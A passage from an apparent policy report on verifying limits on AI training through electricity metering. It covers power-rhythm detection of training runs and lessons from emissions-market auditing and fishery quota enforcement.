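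At a threshold where 1% of inference windows caused a false alarm, the method caught every run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs that drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

### The minimum meter

The next table shows how Kimpson and colleagues' detection rate depends on the meter, again with 1% false alarms.

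| Readings per second | Period over which each reading averages | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | nearly all |
| 2 | none | nearly all |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 0.5 | none | no better than chance |

The meter therefore has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it filters out fast variations before each reading, as many instruments do, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. The wiring and power equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the rhythm through. When the simulation suppressed nearly all variation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to 45–63%.

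Averaging hides the power swing because a reading that covers a whole cycle includes both the high-power and the low-power part. A one-second average of a one-second rhythm is constant. Choukse and colleagues report that electricity companies compare planned with actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A five-minute average covers about 300 training steps and would reduce the 39 MW swing in the earlier example to a few tens of kilowatts at most. An ordinary billing meter that records such averages therefore cannot show whether a site is training.

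Faster instruments are already common on the grid. Phasor measurement units, which monitor voltage and current at key points, can report 30 or 60 times a second. According to Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues' *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), they work well for oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which includes the whole range the simulated detector searched. Grid operators want this data for their own purposes, because regular swings of many megawatts can set off oscillations in the network and strain generator shafts. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, asks the industry to act on these risks in its alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*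 (2026) explains.

### Watching for a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would be too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 windows and an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a running total that starts at 1. For each window they found p, the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and multiplied the total by 1/(2√p). A window with a p of 0.5 lowers the total by 29%, while one with a p of 0.01 multiplies it by five. Five windows in a row with a p of 0.01 would take the total from 1 past the alarm threshold of 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, this rule raised three false alarms.

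Deliberately disguising training runs made them harder to detect, but 87% of runs using the strongest disguise tested were still caught within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another disguise needed 267% more, and every run using it was caught within six hours.

These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Its training model is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked its inference model against recordings from working servers. Some honest training runs may also have a rhythm too slow for the detector. Choukse and colleagues found that the time between power dips can range from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. A ten-second step produces a rhythm of 0.1 Hz, below the search's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. A verifier could search lower frequencies,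 but would need longer frames.

Measures that protect the grid also weaken the signal. Choukse and colleagues describe how the Nvidia feature that keeps a chip's power up when a job stops can also hold it above a chosen floor during the job. In a simulation based on real training data, a floor at 90% of rated power filled in most of each dip and increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or other storage in the racks could smooth the load while wasting less energy. An operator might install either for legitimate reasons, and grid companies may eventually require smoothing. Where storage smooths the load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier's meter has to be closer to the chips.

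### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector responds to any steady rhythm in its range, whatever the cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model but repeat on a cycle similar to training's, including a non-AI program running in a loop, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. They tested three classifiers that used several features of the power record instead of a single score. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of every load's recordings as training. A faster meter would not solve the problem, because no detector can distinguish two loads that produce the same power record.

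Some ordinary inference might also set off the alarm. Operators sometimes dedicate a group of servers to reading prompts, or run a model on a large batch of test questions overnight, and both can involve many chips repeating the same steps together. Hardware can also produce a rhythm. The power draw of an A100 that the researchers measured oscillated at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, because of the chip's own power management, though such oscillations should largely cancel out across thousands of chips. A verifier could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave physicists do for signals from their own instruments, but compiling it would require access to the site's hardware.

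Permitted training is probably the bigger difficulty for a limit on frontier training. If an agreement allows fine-tuning and small training runs, their power draw will have the same kind of rhythm as a frontier run's. The rhythm shows how often the chips finish a step, but not how many operations the step contained, so a detector that recognises training isn't enough to enforce an energy budget for a single run. The verifier still has to estimate the run's size from total energy, with the wide bound on hidden compute that applies to it.

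### What a limit on training should count

Current methods of developing models mix training, which so far has meant the repeated adjustment of parameters, with inference, which has meant everything that a finished model does for its users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts, or rollouts, is inference. Because the model changes after each adjustment, it has to keep producing new rollouts (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). Earlier stages of training mostly process a fixed set of data and do not need this repeated inference.

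Several recent measurements put rollouts at half or more of the total:

| Source | Share taken by rollouts | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) | at least 50% of training time | a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four chips |
| *SRT* (2026) | 65% of training time | average of four algorithms, also with 1.5 billion parameters |
| *SortedRL* (2026) | up to 70% of computing resources | answers of up to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) |

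The first two models are far smaller than frontier models, and shares of time are not the same as shares of energy. But the proportion should be higher for harder tasks, since *SortedRL* predicts that rollouts will take up even more of the time when models work as agents over many steps.

Which electricity an agreement counts could change the effect of its limit severalfold. Suppose an agreement gives each model a budget of 200,000 MWh and counts only the electricity used to adjust parameters. If rollouts take 50% of the energy in a reinforcement learning run, the whole run could use up to 400,000 MWh. If they take 70%, it could use up to about 667,000 MWh.

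Rollouts also complicate detection. *SortedRL* notes that one round typically takes 15–20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. When all the chips alternate between rollouts and training, several consecutive five-minute windows could contain only inference. According to *ReFlow* (2026), many newer systems run both at once on separate groups of machines, and the training machines learn from attempts by slightly older versions of the model. A meter on the rollout machines would then record a load much like that of serving customers. Checking the load against declared work might not help if the operator had declared text generation with the same model.

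Synthetic data raises a similar problem with a longer delay. A developer can have one model write worked solutions or conversations and train another on them months later. The first model's operator may not yet have decided how to use the text when it is written. An agreement could count all computation whose output goes into training, which would cover both synthetic data and rollouts. This rule seems closest to the purpose of a limit, but the verifier would have to trace how the output was used, which power readings can't show.

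AI agents that do AI research would fall outside even that definition. They can propose a better training method, write its code and analyse experimental results, all through inference. Their output is a new method or program, which may never become training data but can still make the next model more capable.

Estimates of how developers divide their computation do not yet resolve these questions. The earlier figure of 80–90% for inference is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes rollouts and research agents. Ostrovsky found that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development computation at three companies. This suggests that a narrow definition of training would miss most of the computation that goes into a new model, although the remainder also includes experiments that are training in the ordinary sense.

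An annual energy allowance for all of a developer's research and development would cover experiments, synthetic data and research agents. Verifiers would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, rather than training from inference, which is no easier to do with a meter. An agent improving the developer's own training code and one improving a customer's software may run the same model on the same chips, so a verifier would need records of who requested each job and where its output went.

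## Measurement and auditing in emissions markets

The third premise in the case for an electricity limit is that operators report truthfully, or that auditors catch them when they do not. Operators would supply the records of who requested each job, and they may have something to hide. Emissions markets have relied on the same premise since the 1990s, with results ranging from very good to terrible. Much of the difference is due to what plants had to measure and who chose and paid the auditors.

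In a cap-and-trade system, a regulator limits total emissions and divides that limit into allowances, which plants can buy and sell. In the US market for sulphur dioxide (SO₂), a cause of acid rain, one allowance permits one ton. Each plant must end the year with enough allowances to cover what it emitted. Suppose two plants emit 1,000 tons each and receive 800 allowances each. If the first cuts its emissions to 600 tons, it can sell 200 allowances to the second, which can then keep emitting 1,000 tons, and together they emit the permitted 1,600. But if the first plant reports 600 tons while still emitting 1,000, it earns the same money from the sale and the true total is 2,000. A tradable energy allowance for AI would create the same incentive to underreport.

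| System | What plants or projects measure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| US Acid Rain Program | SO₂ in the chimney, continuously | the regulator |
| Surat particulate market, India | particulates in the chimney, continuously | the regulator |
| EU Emissions Trading System | mostly fuel and materials used | accredited private firms that the operator hires |
| China's carbon market in 2021 | coal burned, and its carbon content in laboratory tests | private testing and verification firms, then government inspectors |
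| Gujarat pollution audits before reform | air and water samples, on three visits a year | private firms that the plant hires |
| Carbon offsets | emissions compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | private firms that the project developer hires |

### Continuous monitors in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Acid Rain Program. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances have a consistent value only if the agency knows accurately what each plant emits, so the law requires continuous measurement. At most coal plants, instruments in the chimney record the concentration of SO₂ and the flow of gas, which together give the mass of SO₂ emitted each hour.

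According to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024), continuous emission monitoring systems measured 99% of SO₂ emissions in 2023, although only 16% of generating units had them, including all the coal units. Most units that burn gas or oil may instead calculate their emissions from the quantity and quality of their fuel. Plants must test their monitoring systems regularly, and EPA audits the data. More than 99% of the hourly values are valid measurements.

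Power plants emitted 852,000 tons of SO₂ in 2022, 93% less than in 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). Monitoring made this fall easy to verify, but the fall does not measure how well the monitoring works, because other regulations and the move from coal to gas contributed to it.

An operator could try to cheat by switching off the monitor when emissions are high. The US rules discourage this by filling gaps in the data with values that usually count against the plant. The table gives the SO₂ rules in force in July 2026, from eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*. Which rule applies depends on how often the monitor has produced valid data, in most cases over the last 8,760 hours of operation.

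| Share of hours with valid data | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to 95% | up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
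| 80% to 90% | highest of the last 720 valid hours | the same |
| Below 80% | highest concentration the unit could potentially produce | the same |

A plant with a certified backup monitor can use its readings instead and avoid the substitute values altogether.

An electricity agreement could use the same idea, but it should not copy the first row. The 130 MW site with 100,000 H100s draws about 22 MW when idle. Its operator could let the chips idle for an hour, disconnect the meter, train at full power for 24 hours, and let the chips idle again before reconnecting the meter. The rule would assign 22 MW to every missing hour. Eighteen such gaps a year would keep valid data just above 95% and hide about 47,000 MWh, roughly half of what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs on H100s. Inspectors would probably notice eighteen identical faults, but it would still be safer to require a backup meter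 and to count every missing hour at the site's full rated power.

That would protect the energy total, provided the verifier knows how many chips the site has. It would not recover the pattern of power use that distinguishes training from inference. The equivalent rule for a limit on training alone would count every missing hour as training.

### The particulate market in Surat

The US already had a strong regulator when it set up its market. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, tested whether a market would work where enforcement was weak. They helped the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, set up a market in particulates, the fine dust in smoke, in the city of Surat. All 318 plants in the study had to install continuous monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the existing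 rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in their smoke.

Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram and was valid for a single period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade them. The trial covered ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break during the pandemic.

Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Under the old rules, only 66% of plants had met the concentration limit. These are different tests, since a dirty plant in the market could comply by buying more permits. The better evidence is that plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the control group, depending on how the researchers filled in hours when monitors sent no data. They also estimate that the market made any given level of emissions 11% cheaper to achieve.

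In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed monitors polluted as much as plants without them, because the regulator could penalise a plant only on the basis of samples its staff took in person. The monitors affected pollution once plants had to buy permits to cover the emissions recorded. Most large data centres already have an electricity meter, but the Surat result suggests that the meter will change little until an agreement gives its readings legal force.

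Surat also had a missing-data rule, which became harsher as a plant's share of missing data rose. Plants in the market sent data more reliably than the control plants, which had the same equipment but faced no penalty for gaps. The control plants largely caught up later. Average reporting rose to over 85% by the end, still far below the US figure.

The regulator first set the cap too high, at 280 tons a month, because it assumed that plants ran at full capacity and at the highest legal concentration. When monitoring showed that the plants emitted much less, the regulator lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. An electricity limit based on the rated power of servers would probably start too high for the same reason. Metering electricity use for a year before the limit takes effect would help to avoid this.

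*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is introducing a second particulate market, in Ahmedabad, and that the neighbouring state of Maharashtra is developing one for SO₂.

### Private verifiers in Europe and China

The EU Emissions Trading System covers carbon dioxide from power stations and factories above a certain size, among other sources. Most sites calculate their emissions from the fuel and raw materials they use. A national authority approves each site's monitoring plan, and the operator hires a private verifier to check its annual report. National accreditation bodies accredit these verifiers and can suspend any that do poor work.

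The European Commission has regularly reported that operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions hand over enough allowances. This is a good record, but it compares allowances with verified reports, so a plant whose verifier missed a false figure would still count as compliant. Suppliers' accounts give a better reason to trust the reports, because they also record the fuel a power station buys. An operator that left a tenth of its gas out of its report would have to explain the difference between the report and its supplier's accounts.

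Carbon content is harder to check in this way. Chinese power plants calculated their emissions by multiplying the amount of coal they burned by its carbon content, which laboratories measured from samples. The rules assigned a high default value to plants that had no monthly tests. The default gave operators a reason to keep proper records, as in the US, but also a reason to forge missing ones.

China's national market opened in July 2021 and covered 2,162 companies and about 4.5 billion tonnes of emissions, according to China Daily. From October to December that year, the environment ministry sent 31 teams to check emissions reports. Its findings, published in March 2022, included false samples, tampered test reports and fabricated conclusions. China Daily reported that one firm, Zhongtan Nengtou, knew that some of its clients had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and suggested that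 they submit fake ones. Some clients handed over their samples all at once, but the firm still issued a separate report for each month. S&P Global reported a similar finding that a laboratory, Liaoning Dongmei, had changed the dates of samples and tests.

SinoCarbon, a verifier that the ministry also criticised, said that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. If so, its independence would not have helped much, because an honest verifier that reads only an operator's documents can still approve a forgery. A verifier therefore needs some evidence that the operator did not supply.

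The ministry found all this by sending its own inspectors. July 2021 reports of falsified data at Zhongtan Nengtou had prompted it to look more closely, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. In October 2023 the ministry promised to continue its "zero-tolerance" policy on fabricated data, according to CGTN's *China's carbon market forbids data fraud, says official* (2023).

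### The Gujarat audit experiment

The obvious remedy is to stop operators from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with the Gujarat regulator, before the state had an emissions market (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit an annual audit. An auditor visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

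Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

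- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

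Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, audit reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but back-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that is compliant but not implausibly clean, while the back-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limit, compared with 56% in the back-checks. A high official compliance rate, like the EU's, is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless someone independent has repeated the measurements.

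Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The gap between reported and actual compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

More honest reporting also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties once the regulator had true figures, made the largest cuts. A few control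 plants with extremely high readings account for part of the average difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay rules began, but not in the control group. The parts probably also depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers note that back-checkers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

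India has since adopted part of this design nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require auditors to be assigned at random. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause allows a project's owner to commission an audit. The rules create an agency to monitor auditors' performance but do not specify what share of readings to repeat. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

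### Credits against a baseline

The main problem with carbon offsets is that the credits depend on an estimate no auditor can check. An offset project earns credits for reducing emissions below a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without it. Suppose a project has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and emits 60,000, so it can sell 40,000 credits. If emissions without the project would really have been 65,000 tonnes, only 5,000 of those credits represent a reduction. An auditor can measure the 60,000 tonnes but not the 65,000, because the project went ahead.

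The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) allowed projects in developing countries to earn credits that richer countries could use towards their climate targets. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory received thousands of credits for each tonne it destroyed. These credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, so factories could profit by producing more of it.

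Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. The campaign group EIA (2010) had pointed to the same pattern in the factories' own filings, including two plants whose waste rates rose once credits became available. In a comment on Schneider's study, also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) concluded that the CDM's safeguards for keeping baselines realistic had failed.

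The problem also appeared under a separate UN scheme, Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian chemical plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another powerful greenhouse gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that two plants generated dramatically more waste gas in 2013 than in 2008, when crediting began. An accurate gas meter would not have prevented this. The plants did destroy the gas, but they would not have made so much of it without the credits.

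HFC-23 projects were still better than most. Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits. The projects accounted for almost a billion tonnes of credits, a fifth of all those issued. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions:

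| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF₆ destruction | 16% |
| Cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | no statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | no statistically significant reduction |

Offset developers usually choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry, that earlier research had identified as heavily over-credited. They found that 64% of the Verra auditors still active in December 2024 had approved at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Because the researchers chose projects with known problems, and a busy auditor is more likely to have approved one, the 64% is not an error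 rate. It does show that the problem was not limited to a few bad firms. Giles and Coglianese later argued in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that auditing cannot repair the market. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that they attribute the failures partly to money and partly to an unconscious bias towards the client.

### How an electricity limit compares

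A limit on a data centre's total electricity use would be much closer to the US system than to an offset. The meter measures the quantity that the agreement limits, and nobody has to estimate what the site would have used otherwise. Often the utility that sells the electricity also keeps a record. It loses money when a meter reads low, so its interests conflict with those of an operator that wants to hide consumption. This protection is weaker if the operator generates its own power, or if a government owns the utility and wants the training run to go ahead.

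Electricity meter readings are also easier to back-check than chimney samples. In Gujarat, half of the repeat samples came ten or more days after the original, and pollution could have changed in between. Two meters on the same cable should agree at every moment to within their stated accuracy, so an inspector could attach a second meter without warning and compare the readings the same day.

Negotiators could still bring baselines back by accident if they gave out allowances in proportion to past consumption. Any company or state that expected an agreement would then have a reason to use more electricity beforehand, much as the HFC-23 factories made more gas. Surat avoided this by basing free permits on the capacity of each plant's boilers, which the researchers had calculated before the market opened. Credits for using less electricity than forecast would be even worse, since AI companies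 would write many of the forecasts.

The largest risk comes from relying on operators to declare how they split electricity between AI and other work. Suppose a site may use 500,000 MWh a year for AI. Its meter records a million, and the operator declares that half went to AI and half to ordinary cloud services. If AI's true share was 60%, the site exceeded its limit by 100,000 MWh, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, but the meter reading would be the same. The AI share would be like the carbon content of coal in China, a figure that the operator supplies and that is then multiplied by a reliable measurement. An energy budget for a single training run makes this problem worse, because the operator has to divide its electricity among individual models.

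An agreement could reduce the problem by counting all electricity at a site as AI use unless the operator proves otherwise. Operators would then have a reason to put other work in separate buildings with their own meters. But, as with China's default for untested coal, they would also have a reason to falsify evidence. Inspectors would need to check for themselves that the exempt buildings contained no AI chips, and operators should not choose or pay the inspectors.

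A limit on frontier training would also need higher standards than a pollution market. A few plants cheating a little on SO₂ makes the air slightly dirtier, but if one operator hides a large training run, the agreement may have failed at its main purpose. The hardware at New Carlisle would use about 9 million MWh in a year at full power. About 1% of that would supply the 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s, so a reporting error that EPA could tolerate would be large enough to hide the whole run.

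Random checks have a similar weakness. If inspectors repeated a fifth of all monthly readings, as in Gujarat, an operator that falsified every reading for a year would have a 7% chance of escaping detection, but one that falsified a single month's reading would have an 80% chance. A single month would be enough for that run, because 100,000 H100s could finish it in 29 days. Frontier sites are few enough that inspectors could probably check all of them continuously.

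Even perfect meter readings would not test the first premise, that electricity use tracks computation. Greenstone and colleagues describe an earlier particulate market in Chile that limited boiler capacity because regulators could not measure emissions. Plants got no credit for cleaning their smoke, and the market eventually collapsed after many of them switched to natural gas, which made boiler capacity an even poorer guide to pollution. Better auditing would not have helped, because the regulators were checking capacity rather than emissions.

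In the US, Surat and eventually China, emissions markets also had a government that wanted the true figures and could send people into the plants to get them. An international AI agreement might lack this advantage, because a participating government might prefer not to know about undeclared training or might be running it itself. The international verifier would then need its own meters and inspectors, since the national regulator's figures would come from an interested party.

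## Catch monitoring in fishery quotas

Fishery regulators, like emissions regulators, need truthful reports, but they can't rely on chimney monitors or fuel bills. A boat may spend weeks at sea before anyone ashore sees its catch. States also manage some fish stocks jointly, so the organizations they do this through have already had to deal with member governments whose figures are wrong.

### Limits on catch and limits on effort

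A total allowable catch is the weight of fish that boats may take from a stock in a year. Countries that share the stock divide the total between them. If a country doesn't divide its share further, every boat has a reason to catch as much as it can before the season closes. Individual quotas prevent this by giving each boat or company a fixed share. A boat with 2% of a 5,000-tonne limit may catch its 100 tonnes whenever it likes, and in many fisheries it may sell part of its quota.

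Catch limits restrict an output, but regulators can instead restrict inputs, such as days at sea or engine power. Besides setting catch limits, the EU caps the total tonnage and engine power of each member state's fleet, according to Seas At Risk (2026), an association of environmental groups. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) also uses kilowatt-days, engine power multiplied by days at sea, as a measure of a boat's fishing effort. A boat with a 500 kW engine that fishes for 120 days uses 60,000 kilowatt-days. An energy allowance in megawatt-hours is also power multiplied by time, except that the power figure for a boat comes from a certificate instead of a meter.

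Individual quotas have a fairly good record. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 121 fisheries that had tradable quotas with about 11,000 that did not. By 2003, the share that had collapsed, meaning that their catch had fallen below 10% of its historical maximum, was about half as large among the quota fisheries as among the others. Critics objected that catch is a poor guide to how many fish are left, since a strict limit also lowers the catch. They also objected that countries may have introduced quotas mainly where management was already good, which Costello and colleagues had tried to correct for statistically. Chu (2009), in *Thirty Years Later*, found that 12 of 20 fish stocks had grown after individual quotas began, while the other eight kept declining.

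Limits on fishing effort seem to do worse than limits on catch. *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?* (Melnychuk et al., 2012) covers 345 stocks. Boats overexploited 9% of the stocks with divided quotas, 13% of those with only a fleet-wide catch limit, and 41% of those with effort limits. Region mattered more than the type of limit, and neither kind of catch limit detectably affected stock size. The comparison is still discouraging for an electricity limit, which restricts an input, as effort limits do.

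### Southern bluefin tuna

Japan, Australia and New Zealand have limited their catches of southern bluefin tuna since 1985, and in 1993 they set up a joint commission, the CCSBT, to manage the stock. The fish is valuable, and Japan eats most of the catch as sashimi. According to the NZ Herald, until 2006 Japanese boats reported their own catches to Japan's Fisheries Agency, which closed the season when the total reached the national quota.

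Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, describe how long it took to discover that the catch reports were wrong. Some scientists had suspected it since the early 1990s. In December 1996, a surveillance flight found at least 50 tuna boats in an area that Japan had closed to fishing, and 40 of them could be identified as Japanese. Japan added some rules for its fleet, but the CCSBT set up no independent check on catches. In the late 1990s, Japanese markets appeared to be selling more of the tuna than the members' combined quotas allowed. The CCSBT's scientists received an analysis of these sales, but it was withdrawn because of doubts about the market data.

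Australia raised the matter again in 2005, partly on evidence from its own fishing industry, and the two governments agreed to an independent review. The reviewers compared sales at Japanese wholesale markets with reported catches. The comparison was difficult because some tuna never passes through those markets, some passes through more than one, and frozen fish can stay in storage for years. The reviewers disagreed on some details and gave two sets of estimates, but both put the unreported catch at roughly 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 onwards, the unreported catch exceeded Japan's reported catch.

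The review could not determine who had caught the fish, as the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)* notes. The CCSBT's scientists assumed that Japanese boats had taken a large part of the catch. In the CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season*, Japan reported catching 7,855 tonnes in 2005, 1,790 more than its quota. It then accepted a cut in its annual quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). Japan also gave each boat its own quota, required a tag on every fish, and limited landings to eight ports, where officials inspect every landing.

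The market figures suggest little or no unreported catch from 1984 to 1988, when the Japanese fleet said it could not catch its full quota. The large discrepancies began after the members cut the limit by about half for 1989. This pattern depends on an uncertain estimate of how much tuna bypassed the markets, but it makes sense, since a boat gains little by hiding fish it could legally report. A trial year of metering would help negotiators set an electricity limit, but accurate readings in that year would not show that operators will stay honest once the limit restricts them.

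Observers on boats did not reveal the problem either. They recorded catch rates similar to or slightly lower than those in the logbooks, even in New Zealand waters, where nearly every boat carried an observer in later years. Polacheck and Davies suggest that boats may have caught the missing tuna outside the official season or in other waters, and logged it as bigeye, which is hard to distinguish from it once the fish are gutted and frozen. The official season covered at most 36% of the days on which the authorised boats could have fished. Inspectors could likewise find every meter at every declared data centre accurate while the prohibited training happens somewhere else.

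### Carlos Rafael

The tuna markets were a useful check because the people who kept the sales records did not report the catch. US regulators try to build in the same check by requiring a report from the boat's operator on each trip and another from the dealer who buys the fish, so an operator who misreports the catch normally needs a dealer who will lie too.

Carlos Rafael of New Bedford, Massachusetts, owned more than 30 fishing boats and the dealer that bought their fish, Carlos Seafood. A case summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes how he falsified the trip reports and the dealer reports together. When his boats caught a species with a strict quota, he reported it as haddock or another species with a generous one. According to the US Department of Justice, he misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish (355 tonnes) between 2012 and January 2016.

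The two reports matched each other, but not the records of later sales. Saving Seafood, a fishing industry website, gives an example from the indictment. For one day's landing, Carlos Seafood recorded buying 840 pounds of dabs, a flatfish with a strict quota, but its records of sales to other businesses showed about 5,200 pounds.

Rafael explained the scheme to federal agents who were posing as organised crime figures wanting to buy the business. The discrepancy had not prompted their investigation. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2017 (Press Herald, *The Codfather fishing magnate gets nearly 4 years for evading fishing quotas*, 2017). A 2019 settlement with the US fisheries regulator also required him to pay about $3 million, give up the dealer permit and leave commercial fishing (NOAA Fisheries, *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael*).

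An AI company that trains its models in its own data centres would be in Rafael's position, since it would keep both the site's record of who used the chips and the customer's record of what they were used for. At a site like New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, two companies hold those records. A false account would need both to cooperate, which they might do because both earn money from the work. A verifier comparing several records should therefore count how many separate parties would have to lie for all of them to be wrong, since electricity bills, network traffic and maintenance logs add little if one company controls them all.

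### Fish that never reach the dock

A quota may also fail even when every landing report is true. Suppose a boat has quotas of 10 tonnes of cod and 100 tonnes of haddock, and its nets bring up one tonne of cod for every five of haddock. It has used all its cod quota after catching 50 tonnes of haddock. If it keeps fishing until it fills its haddock quota and throws the extra cod overboard, it lands exactly its quota of each fish. But it has caught 20 tonnes of cod, and many of the discarded fish die.

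The EU's landing obligation, phased in from 2015 to 2019, requires boats to bring ashore all their catch of quota species, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that member states have made little progress in enforcing it and audits point to extensive illegal discarding in several sea areas.

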